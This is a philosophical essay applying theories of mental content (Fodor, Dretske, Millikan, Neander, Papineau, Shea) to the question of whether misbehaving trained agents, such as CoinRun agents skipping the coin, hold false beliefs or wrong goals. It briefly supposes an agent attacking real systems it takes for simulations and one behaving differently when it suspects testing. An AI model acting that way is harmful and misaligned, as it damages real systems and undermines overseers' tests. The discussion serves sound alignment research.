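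Investigators can't get these assumptions from observation, and a bad one may lead to a confident mistake. If an investigator assumes noisy rationality and the agent repeats the same error for a systematic reason, the investigator will mistake the error for something the agent wants. In CoinRun, the investigator would conclude that the agent wants to reach the wall. Psychologists have studied for decades which biases are typical in people. Much less is known about which are typical in neural networks, and a list of human biases may be the wrong place to start.

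The third option is to watch the agent in many more environments, which removes some of the ambiguity. Placing the coin somewhere new separates "get the coin" from "reach the end" for any agent that knows where the coin is. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing optimal behaviour across a full enough range of environments determines the reward, apart from harmless changes of scale. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds get tighter when the agent is grounded in several environments instead of one. But each of these results assumes that the agent is optimal or that its beliefs are accurate in the environments observed. A and B will keep choosing alike in every new environment unless one of those environments fixes their beliefs or lets the agents influence whether the target is real.

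Controlled changes to the agent's information may achieve more than adding environments. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often an agent makes each choice under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer knows how the information relates to the true state. *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* (UCLA Economics) describes an application to discrimination. An employer who turns down applicants from some group may dislike the group or may believe that its members are less productive. The first explanation is the human version of a wrong goal, and the second of a false belief.

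Tsakas objects that this method needs many independent observations, which nobody can collect for a one-off event such as an election. The objection applies less to software, since an experimenter can run the same agent on the same task thousands of times. The method also requires the agent to interpret the information as the experimenter intends, which is harder to ensure because an agent that suspects it is being tested may not do so.

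## The disjunction problem

Agents A and B assigned different probabilities to "real", and both descriptions assumed that each agent had a state representing whether the system was real. An investigator has to establish that too, because a state that looks like a belief that the system is real might instead be a belief that it holds customer data.

A state's content, or what it is about, helps determine whether the state is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends both on the weather and on its being a belief about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot might be false on the same day. Similarly, the content of a desire determines what would satisfy it.

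Calling something a misperception assumes an answer about what the agent's representations mean. For example, saying that a CoinRun network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape for a coin assumes that the feature that responded means "coin". If it means "curved yellow-brown thing", the network perceived the shape correctly, and the fault is in how much it values such things.

### The crude causal theory

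Perhaps the simplest theory of content is that a state means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. In this theory, each occurrence of an internal symbol denotes its cause, and the symbol in general stands for whatever property reliably causes it. For example, the internal symbol HORSE means "horse" because horses cause it.

The theory appeals to philosophers who want to explain content without presupposing it, since causation involves no meanings or intentions. It also improves on the older idea that a representation resembles what it represents. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both, but it is a photograph of the one who stood in front of the camera. People who study neural networks rely on a similar idea when they call a unit a "coin detector" because coins activate it.

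Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argued that causal theories have trouble allowing for error. In what became the standard example, somebody sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. The argument runs as follows:

1. HORSE means whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses cause HORSE, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. HORSE therefore correlates better with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with "horse".
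4. So HORSE means "horse or cow on a dark night", and it is true when a cow on a dark night causes it.

By this reasoning nobody could ever make a mistake, because whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of the content. Fodor's objection is called the disjunction problem because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, argues that cows can't be ruled out as a reliable cause of HORSE just because they rarely cause it, since any cause becomes reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail. Some mistakes are also systematic. If a person always takes shrews for mice, shrews trigger their MOUSE symbol very reliably.

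Some unwanted causes are not errors. Boghossian (1991), in *Naturalizing Content*, points out that a thought about platypuses may lead to a thought about cows without any error. There are also intermediate causes, such as the pattern of light that a horse casts on the retina. If HORSE means that pattern, applying it to a cow at night is again no mistake, since the pattern was there. Similarly, if a network receives only pixels, its coin feature might be about coins or about a certain patch of pixels.

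A theory of content must therefore pick one cause out of many without relying on what the state already means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers have not agreed on any theory that does this. Teleosemantic theories try to do it with functions. Two other well-known proposals use training and dependence between causes, respectively.

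### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske developed the first of these in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Cohen, in *Information and Content*, explains, Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. Information in this sense can't be false. To make room for error, Dretske separated the period in which a learner acquires a symbol from the time afterwards:

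1. During learning, a teacher keeps conditions good enough that only horses trigger HORSE.
2. The information that HORSE carries during this period fixes its content as "horse".
3. HORSE keeps this content when learning is over.
4. If a cow on a dark night then triggers HORSE, the resulting belief is false.

This theory seems to suit artificial agents, which usually have an explicit training period. Fodor objects that no principled moment separates learning a symbol from using it. For a network, there may be such a moment, because engineers know when they stopped changing its weights. Fodor also objects that the theory doesn't cover innate representations, which matters less for a network that started from random weights.

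Other objections are at least as serious for machines as for people. Cummins notes that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, and few networks reach perfect accuracy either. Cohen reports the philosopher Barry Loewer's example of a child who learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. The child's word means aardvarks, but Dretske's theory implies that it means pictures of aardvarks. The theory also implies that if an agent had trained only on simulated servers, its SERVER symbol would mean "simulated server", and the agent would be wrong every time it applied the symbol to a real one.

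In his main objection, Fodor grants that training was free of error. If a cow on a dark night triggers HORSE after training, then presumably one would also have triggered it during training if the learner had met one. Dretske can't set this aside, because his notion of information depends on what would happen as well as on what did. Fodor points out that Dretske accepts this type of reasoning elsewhere. On a planet with both water and a different liquid that looks just like it, a person might learn the concept "water" only from the second liquid. Dretske says this person's concept covers both liquids. By the same reasoning, HORSE covers horses and cows on dark nights.

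Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner for calling the cow a horse. Fodor objects that this reply makes content depend on what the teacher would approve of, instead of on what the symbol correlates with. He also objects that it explains the learner's content by the teacher's intentions, which themselves have content.

The second answer is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the "teacher" can be a short program that gives reward only for coins. If the CoinRun agent had reached a bare wall in training, the program would have withheld the reward, which requires no intentions. But that correction might well have produced a different network, and it is unclear why training that an agent never had should determine what its states mean now.

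If Dretske instead counts only what actually happened in training, nothing in the training record favours "coin" over "end of the level", because in ordinary CoinRun levels a state triggered by coins correlated just as closely with the end of the level. Dretske's full definition might even exclude both. On that definition, one piece of information is nested in another if the second carries the first, and a signal's content can't be nested in anything else the signal carries. Cohen observes that if two properties go together as a matter of law, each is nested in the other, so neither can be the content. The coin is at the end of the level only because of a rule in the level generator, but that rule had no exceptions in training.

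### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that cows on dark nights trigger HORSE only because horses do, while horses would trigger it whatever cows did. In the 1990 version that Cohen sets out, a symbol S means p if

1. it is a law that ps cause S,
2. ps have actually caused S, and
3. for every other property q whose instances cause S, the law that qs cause S depends asymmetrically on the law that ps cause S.

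One law depends asymmetrically on a second if breaking the second would break the first, but not vice versa. For example, if horses stopped triggering HORSE, cows seen at night would stop triggering it too. But if a person learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, horses would still trigger HORSE.

This dependence holds at a single time, so the order in which the links were learned doesn't matter. The theory also covers causes that involve no error, such as the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which triggers DOG only because dogs do. Fodor claims only that these conditions are sufficient for content, so a state that fails them may still have content for some other reason.

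For diagnosis, the theory has an obvious attraction. It needs no training record, and an experimenter could in principle break one link inside a network and see whether the other survives. Cummins gives a reason to doubt that the result would be clear. The example is about mice and shrews, but it works equally well for horses and cows. Horses produce a horsey look, which triggers HORSE, and a cow at night triggers HORSE by producing the same look. There are two ways to stop horses from triggering HORSE:

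- Stop the look from triggering HORSE. Cows then stop triggering it too, as Fodor requires.
- Stop horses from having the look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease. Cows at night still trigger HORSE, so their link didn't depend on horses after all.

To get the right answer, Fodor has to break the horse's link in the first way, but the cow's link by changing how cows look. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against using different rules for the two links, but he doubts that such a contrived definition explains why HORSE means "horse".

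HORSE might mean "horsey look" rather than "horse". Horses trigger HORSE only through some look or sound, and the look would trigger HORSE even if no horse had produced it, so the dependence seems to favour "horsey look". Boghossian quotes Fodor's reply that almost any glimpse or whiff can make a person think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs, so there is no definite list of appearances for the symbol to mean. That is fairly plausible for people, but less so for an agent that picks each move from a single image and has few background beliefs, if any.

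Another problem, raised by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a microelectrode in the brain could presumably trigger HORSE whether or not horses can, which violates the third condition. In *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, Uslu (2024) defends the theory overall but finds no concrete evidence that such cases depend on the ordinary link between horses and HORSE. Artificial networks make the problem worse because an experimenter can set any unit to any value. If Fodor's conditions have to cover such interventions, few states of a network could meet them.

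The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called "jade" before they could distinguish them. Anything that stopped one from triggering JADE would have stopped the other, so neither link was more basic, and Fodor's conditions assign JADE no meaning. An agent that can't distinguish a good simulation from a real system would be in the same position, and this is the type of case in which an investigator most wants to know whether the agent had a false belief.

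Several critics think that the theory gets the explanation backwards. If a cow's power to trigger a pattern of neural activity depends on a horse's power to do so, the natural explanation is that the pattern means "horse" and people mistake cows for horses. But that explanation presupposes the content that the theory was supposed to explain. Cummins illustrates this with a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are very rare, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews, and she wouldn't recognize a mouse if she saw one. Her symbol means "mouse" because catching a mouse is the point of the training, although neither its causal link to mice nor its causal link to shrews is clearly more basic.

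Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory reduces to one Fodor rejects, on which a symbol means whatever triggers it in ideal conditions. If every other cause of HORSE depends on horses, there must be some possible situation in which only horses trigger it. Fodor's theory then has the same weakness as the one he rejects, because which conditions are ideal depends on what the symbol means. As Cohen observes, looking through a microscope is a bad way to find out whether there is an aardvark in the room, but the only way to find out whether there is a paramecium.

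### From beliefs to goals

The same problem arises for goals. Applied to desire, the crude theory implies that an agent wants whatever its internal state makes it pursue. No agent could then pursue the wrong thing by mistake, and every competent failure off-distribution would count as a wrong goal.

Suppose an agent has a state, TARGET, that makes the agent approach whatever triggered the state. (The real CoinRun agent may have no such state.) Both coins and end walls trigger TARGET. The agent may want coins and have a faulty coin detector, or it may want "coin or end wall" and have a perfect detector for that. The table gives three such cases. The second is based on the maze agent that went for a yellow star. In the third, the state makes the agent attack instead of approach.

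| What triggers the state | What the agent does | Narrow content: perceptual error | Wide content: wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins and end walls | Runs to an end wall | Wants coins, and falsely believes this is one | Wants coins or end walls, and correctly believes this is one or the other |
| Yellow gems and yellow stars | Goes to a yellow star | Wants yellow gems, and falsely believes this is one | Wants yellow objects, and correctly believes this is one |
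| Simulated systems, and real ones with test-like file names | Attacks a real system with test-like file names | Wants to attack simulations, and falsely believes this is one | Wants to attack anything simulated or with test-like file names, and correctly believes this qualifies |

The same misbehaviour counts as a perceptual error if we assign the agent's representation a narrow content, and as a wrong goal if we assign it a wider one. The agent's behaviour and the network's weights and activations are the same either way.

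"Coin or end wall" sounds artificial, but "yellow object" is no stranger than "yellow gem", so the wide contents can't all be dismissed as contrived. Robert Rupert's "best test" theory avoids contrived contents by allowing a symbol to mean only a natural kind, such as a biological species. The symbol means the kind that triggers it most consistently. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a kind that triggers the symbol in three encounters out of three beats one that does so in four out of six. Coins, walls and computer systems are not natural kinds, so the theory doesn't apply to them. If it did, it might give an unwelcome answer, because an agent that responded to every end wall but only to some coins would have a symbol that meant "end wall".

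A state's content is harder to reassign when the state is connected to many others. If an agent reaches a wall, finds that its coin count has not gone up and resumes searching, "coin" fits its behaviour better than "coin or end wall". An agent that simply approaches whatever triggers TARGET provides no such evidence. In 1994, Fodor used the role of symbols in inference to settle some choices between contents, although Cohen notes that others dispute this solution.

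The disjunction problem is separate from the trade-off between probability and utility, which concerns how strongly an agent believes and wants things whose content is already known. The disjunction problem concerns what the agent believes and wants, and it would remain even if an investigator could read every probability and utility inside the network exactly. Reassigning content can also disguise a positive taste for harm, which the trade-off cannot do. The agent in the last row of the table can be described either as wanting to attack only simulations or as wanting to attack some real systems too.

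The correction test also depends on what TARGET means. Suppose an experimenter switches TARGET off when the agent meets an end wall, and the agent stops approaching it. If TARGET means "coin", the experimenter has removed a false belief, and the failure was a perceptual error. If TARGET means "coin or end wall", the belief was true. In that case the agent stopped because it lost correct information, so the result is not evidence that it had the intended goal.

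## Content from function: teleosemantic theories

Teleosemantic theories try to explain what a state is about by its function. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we call it a failed heart. Similarly, a state can have the function of matching some condition in the world and fail to match it. HORSE can mean "horse" even though cows on dark nights trigger it, as long as its function is to match horses.

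Dretske adopted this idea a few years after proposing his theory of the learning period. Feser (2010) explains it with a doorbell. If the bell malfunctions and rings by itself, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. But the bell has this function only because people gave it one, and people's intentions already have content. A theory of content needs functions that don't depend on anybody's intentions, and natural selection seems to provide them.

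### Functions without a designer

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both published teleosemantic theories in 1984. Most such theories rely on selected-effect functions. A trait's selected-effect function is what earlier instances of the trait did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the trait. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is a function of the heart.

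The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a more general distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Suppose a sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, but there is selection for small size and not for greenness, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. In the same way, there was selection of noisy hearts but selection for pumping.

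A trait doesn't have to perform its function often. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out of the eye. The rare successes can be enough to preserve it. Teleosemantic theories therefore don't require representations to be reliable, a requirement that caused much trouble for causal theories. An alarm state could be false most of the time and still mean "danger".

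In these theories, a trait's function usually depends on its recent history. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Many teleosemantic theorists also count learning as a source of functions, since reward can preserve some of an animal's states and eliminate others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat claims about function as purely descriptive. Calling a heart defective compares it with what earlier hearts did, without implying anything about what ought to happen.

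### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving objects. In a pond these are often flies, but the frog will also snap at a small dark pellet. A visual state, R, triggers the snap. If R means "food", the frog misperceives the pellet. If R means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog perceives the pellet correctly but pursues a poor stand-in for food.

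Millikan's theory implies that the frog misperceives. In this theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. For example, a beaver that sees danger splashes the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover, which is useful only if there is danger. The splash means danger at that time and place, because that is what splashes had to correspond to on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive.

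In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that works the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism's function is to provide food. When it did so in the past, it was because R occurred when food was within reach, so R means roughly "frog food here now" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

On those occasions the frog also needed oxygen, the fly had to be uninfected, and it helped if no crow was nearby. Does R mean "uninfected food with no crow about"? Millikan's defenders can exclude oxygen because it is there whether or not R occurs. Millikan excludes the crow and the infection on the ground that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about them. This reply gives the producer's sensitivities a larger role than they had in early statements of the theory, and some critics think the reply fails.

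Karen Neander's theory starts from those sensitivities. A sensory system functions to respond to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what selection favoured the system for responding to. The frog's visual system responds to a combination of size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. R therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet.

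Neander adds a condition to explain why R represents the object and not the pattern of light, which the frog's eye responds to first. Without it, this reasoning might seem to imply that R means the light. The condition is that selection favoured responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. This is a little like Fodor's asymmetric dependence, except that the asymmetry lies in the reasons for selection.

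On Neander's account, frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things of the right kind. The book review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* describes how Neander supports her view with research on toads catching prey. She argues that visual content must be something that later processing can extract from the retina. This is a good argument if we assign content to explain how a toad's vision works, but it is less clearly relevant if we want to explain why toads eat what they eat.

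Nicholas Agar's 1993 work on what frogs believe includes both sets of properties in the content. On this view, selection favoured R because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, so R means "small, dark, moving frog food" and is false when the pellet triggers it. Manolo Martínez instead proposes that R represents the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, so its content is closer to "fly".

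Paul Pietroski's imaginary case makes the choice between false belief and wrong goal explicit. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks these kimu see red and want to see it. Millikan accepts that in her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way".

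Pietroski suggests a behavioural test, but its result fits either account. If someone put up a red flag where many snorf had gathered, the kimu would hurry towards it. If the state means "red", the kimu perceive the flag correctly and have a desire that gets them eaten. If it means "fewer snorf this way", they want safety and have a false belief about where to find it. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Her defence assumes that the point of assigning content is to make behaviour look rational, which Neander's supporters need not accept.

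### Papineau's desires and Shea's tasks

Papineau's theory starts with desire. A desire's content is the result that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. For example, if a person wants food and looks in the fridge, the belief behind this action has the content "there is food in the fridge", because that is the condition under which looking there gets them food.

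If belief depends on desire in this way, desire cannot also depend on belief, or the theory would be circular. A circular theory would let different pairs of belief and desire fit the same behaviour, much as different pairs of probabilities and utilities can fit the same choices. A person who goes to the fridge might want food and believe that there is food in it, or want cold air and believe that the fridge is cold. In either case, going to the fridge satisfies the desire if the belief is true. Papineau avoids the circularity by using the desire's history to determine what it is for. If selection favoured the desire because it led to eating, it is a desire for food, and the belief must be about food too.

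Some desires don't have this kind of history. Nobody's ancestors benefited from a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, and a wish for sunny weather cannot cause sunshine. Papineau could reply that only basic desires need a history. Once basic beliefs and desires have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can combine these concepts into new desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is promising only if someone works it out in detail.

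It is also unclear which result a desire is for. A desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and then to greater fitness, and selection favoured it for all three. Papineau treats the desire as a single component of the animal and chooses its most immediate result, which excludes nutrients and fitness. Whether someone has made a mistake can depend on this choice. For example, a person might drink a diet soda because of an inherited taste for sweet things. They have got what they wanted if the desire is for sweetness, but they have acted on a false belief if it is for sugar.

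In his early work, Papineau doubted whether creatures without beliefs and desires have states with definite contents. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he allows them contents, but only relative to a biological system, so the same state may have different contents as a component of different systems. In 2016 he proposed a general account, in which a state means whatever condition ensures that the behaviour it produces will perform the system's function. On this account, R is false of the pellet if the function of the frog's tongue system is to catch food.

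Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines a system's achievements with the information it uses. The theory has two main parts:

- A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilized.
- An *exploitable relation* connects the system's internal states with the world in a way that helps it to perform the task. The simplest example is a correlation.

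A state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task. The frog's state R therefore represents a fly at a particular place, although R may correlate more closely with a pattern of light on the retina. The light helps to explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with flies. Shea thinks there is no fact about whether R means "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and uses "flyish" to cover both. A pellet is neither a fly nor a flying nutritious object, so R is false of it.

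This theory also excludes some disjunctive contents. Suppose a species of frog evolved by eating exactly three species of fly. Shea argues that R still wouldn't mean "a fly of species 1, 2 or 3", because an arbitrary list is a poor causal explanation of why the behaviour persisted. Unlike Neander, Shea doesn't require the content to cause the state. If R responded to patches of light on the ground where prey usually landed a moment later, it would represent the prey. So the kimu's state represents the direction without snorf.

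### Bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

Dretske's example is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets called magnetosomes. Kirschvink, in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria*, explains that these bacteria live in low-oxygen places where mud meets water. If something stirs up the mud and exposes them to oxygen-rich water, those from the northern hemisphere swim rapidly towards magnetic north. The earth's magnetic field dips downwards in that hemisphere, so following it takes them back to the mud. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) adds that bacteria in the southern hemisphere swim towards magnetic south, which also takes them down.

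Suppose someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere. Its magnets still line up with the field and it still swims north, but in the south this takes it up, towards oxygen that may kill it. Holding a bar magnet near the water can have the same effect in the north. No part of the bacterium has broken, and none of its ancestors had to cope with a field that pointed the other way.

Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be one. But the magnets' function might be to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water or simply the direction of magnetic north. They did the first by doing the second, and selection favoured both. If the function is to indicate magnetic north, the moved bacterium has made no mistake. (With a bar magnet, we would have to say "local magnetic north".)

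Giving the bacterium another way of finding mud, such as a light sensor, wouldn't help, because its state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can learn any number of new signs of the same condition, there is no fixed list of signs for its state to represent, so the state must represent the condition itself. A bacterium can't learn new signs, so it never makes a definite error. The requirement also seems to imply that innate senses can never misrepresent anything, and Dretske later dropped it as a general rule. Philosophers disagree about whether learning would have solved the problem.

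The theories describe the moved bacterium quite differently. The entries for Neander, Papineau and Shea apply their general principles to this case.

| Theory | What the state of the magnets represents | What goes wrong in the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's 1986 theory | Nothing definite | The bacterium comes to harm without a definite error |
| Millikan | Oxygen-free water lies this way | The representation is false |
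| Neander | Magnetic north lies this way | The representation is true, but swimming north is now harmful |
| Papineau's 2016 theory | Swimming this way will do its job | The representation is false |
| Shea | Oxygen-free water lies this way, if it represents anything | The representation is false, or there was none |

According to DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan's reason is that the magnets direct the bacterium away from oxygen, and going north was never useful to it in itself. Neander emphasizes that the magnets respond to the field and not to oxygen. Her condition about means doesn't extend the content to oxygen-free mud, because the mud doesn't cause the field to point as it does.

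Shea's theory is harder to apply because it requires robustness. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes has no task function, because it responds to a single type of input. A bacterium that only followed its magnets might also lack one. Real ones also swim in response to high oxygen levels, so they may narrowly qualify.

These verdicts depend on getting the biology right. In 2006, scientists reported a bacterium from New England, nicknamed the barbell, that swims south in response to high oxygen. That should take it up, away from the low-oxygen water it supposedly needs. Either the bacterium does badly or its magnets have some other function. If the latter, a philosopher who assumed the usual function would misidentify the content of its states.

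### Does selection fix a single content?

Fodor objected that appeals to selection don't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and the content of R changes with the description.

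Sober's distinction provides a partial answer. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them makes a causal difference, as with size and colour in the sieve. Selection favours a trait for the property that makes the difference, so the other property is not part of the content. For example, if every fly in the pond had hatched on the same side of it, R would still not mean "thing from that side".

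But in the frog's case both properties play a causal role. The fly's look triggers the tongue, and its nutrients feed the frog. Neander herself illustrated this problem with a change in the haemoglobin of a population of antelopes. The new form took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground with richer pasture, which improved their health and so their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the change because of all these effects. R has a similar history, which includes both the fly's look and its food value.

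Each theory resolves this by choosing a stage of the sequence on principle. Neander chooses what the producer responds to, and Millikan chooses what the consumer needed. Both principles are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the pellet, and selection history alone does not seem to favour either.

Another response is to accept the indeterminacy, so that there is no fact about whether the frog misperceived the pellet or correctly perceived a poor stand-in for food. Dennett finds this harmless, and Bergman (2024) defends it as an acceptable feature of teleosemantics, comparing it to ordinary vagueness. It would explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog. Bergman thinks that human beliefs and desires escape the problem, and Papineau also bases his reply to Fodor on the structure of belief and desire. A person who believes that something is food can draw conclusions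 that don't follow from its being small and dark, whereas the frog's R leads only to a snap of the tongue.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical creatures can have different beliefs. Donald Davidson illustrated this in 1987 with Swampman, a perfect copy of Davidson formed by an accidental collision of particles. Swampman talks like Davidson and even his friends can't tell them apart. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so its parts have no selected-effect functions, and standard teleosemantic theories imply that it has no beliefs or desires.

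The same would be true of an accidental copy of a northern bacterium that appeared in the southern hemisphere. The copy and the original would both swim up and die there, but only the original could have misrepresented anything.

Many people find this implausible, especially for Swampman. Defenders of teleosemantics have given at least four replies:

- Anything in nature that looks as well designed as an eye has a history of selection. Neander argues that we are so used to this that we wrongly attribute functions to Swampman's parts, and then contents to its states.
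- Millikan and Neander compare their theories with the discovery that water is H2O. In 1700, it was natural to think that there could be water without H2O, but there couldn't be. It may be just as natural, and just as wrong, to think that Swampman has beliefs.
- Papineau replies that teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if a merely possible creature has beliefs of another sort. Peter Schulte objects that a theory which admits this has given up on reducing content to function.
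- Some philosophers use functions that don't require selection. For Bence Nanay, a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman has functions from the start. This account of function has drawn heavy criticism too.

Shea's theory is a compromise, because an outcome's contribution to survival can also stabilize it. Swampman would start without contents but could acquire them after its behaviour had kept it alive for a while.

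The comparison with water is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the theory still makes errors harder to diagnose. A chemist can test a sample of water without knowing where it came from, whereas on a historical theory, no examination of the bacterium alone could show whether its state was false.

### States that describe and direct at once

Some representations work like beliefs and others work like desires, though a creature with representations may not have both kinds. Millikan illustrates the difference with an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be an inventory of what is in a bag or a shopping list of what to put there. Beliefs are like the inventory, which is wrong if it doesn't match what is in the bag, while desires are like the shopping list, where a mismatch means that the contents of the bag are wrong.

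Millikan argues that the simplest representations both describe and direct. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to eat. The call describes because it can serve its function only if there is food, and it directs because its function is to make the chicks come. Its contents are roughly "here's food now" and "come here now and eat". The chicks respond to the call directly, without first forming a belief about food and then consulting a desire to eat. Millikan named such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

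In her view, these are more primitive than beliefs and desires, not combinations of them. An animal must combine information about how things are with a goal before either is useful. Combining them takes some practical reasoning, so pure beliefs and desires probably evolved later. She suspects that human intentions are still of the older type, since an intention to do something both guides the action and gives the person information about what will happen.

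The correction test doesn't work for such states. Suppose a hen calls when there is no food, and a chick runs to her. The call was false, so on Millikan's theory there is a definite error. But we can't ask what the chick would do with the same goal and true information, because a single state supplies both. Silencing the call removes both the false description and the instruction, so the chick would stop running whichever was at fault.

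Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan's theory makes this problem universal. In outline:

1. A representation stands between a producer and a consumer.
2. Some condition must explain how the consumer succeeded in the past, so every representation describes that condition.
3. The representation's job is to make the consumer produce some effect, so every representation also directs that effect.
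4. Therefore every representation necessarily both describes and directs, and no creature could have a pure belief or a pure desire.

To avoid this conclusion, Millikan and Papineau argue that a state stops directing when it no longer leads to any particular behaviour. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet may lead a person to fetch it, or to conclude that Susan has returned it. Artiga replies that this answer undermines the theory's account of description, on which a state describes whatever its consumer needed to produce its effects. If there are no particular effects, it is unclear what the consumer needed, and so what the state describes.

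A defender might say that the umbrella belief does have a general effect: it helps satisfy whatever desires the person has. Papineau's account of belief is already close to this. This reply would give every belief the same rather empty instruction, roughly "satisfy your desires", but that seems a tolerable drawback if the theory can then distinguish beliefs from desires.

Ward (2026) argues that describing a state as directive is useful when it explains how a system reaches the same outcome in varying conditions. The state must therefore contribute to the outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. Ward concludes that directive representations are much rarer than philosophers have assumed. The moved bacterium probably has none. High oxygen makes it swim north, and when swimming north brings it to more oxygen, it keeps going. If it had a separate goal of reaching low oxygen, it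 could try another direction.

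## What training selects for

The moved bacterium can be in error only because natural selection gave its magnets a function. A trained network has no ancestors, but an algorithm adjusted its weights in many small steps to raise its reward or to lower its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. If this training history gives the network's internal states functions, teleosemantic theories apply to them. We might then be able to use these theories to work out whether the agent that runs past the coin is mistaken about the coin or wants something else.

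### Functions without reproduction

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can give functions to parts of a network much as selection gives them to parts of an animal. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that have the wrong ones. A feature survives because of something it did, and doing that is its function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes the same case for language models, where the function of a configuration of weights is its role in lowering the loss. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) follows Shea in counting evolution, learning and design as sources of functions.

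One objection is that networks don't reproduce. On Millikan's theory, an item normally gets its function from earlier items that it copies. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops this requirement and holds that differential retention within a population is enough. Defenders of Millikan dispute the change. It is also unclear what the population would be in training, which usually alters one network instead of choosing among many. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, describes a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing.

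Circuits inside a single network might compete during training. Brown and Young trained maze agents that mostly learned to fetch two targets in succession. When the second target shared its colour or shape with the first, the agents came to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The feature they already valued seems to have limited how much they learned to value the new one. This is a sort of competition, though it is hard to say where one circuit ends and another begins.

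Another difference is that mutations are random, whereas training calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls this the crucial disanalogy with natural selection, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which discusses this type of training as a form of cumulative selection, raises the same objection. The objection seems less serious for a theory of content. Such a theory requires that a feature's effects explain why the feature persists, and training that calculates those effects meets this requirement at least as directly as random mutation does.

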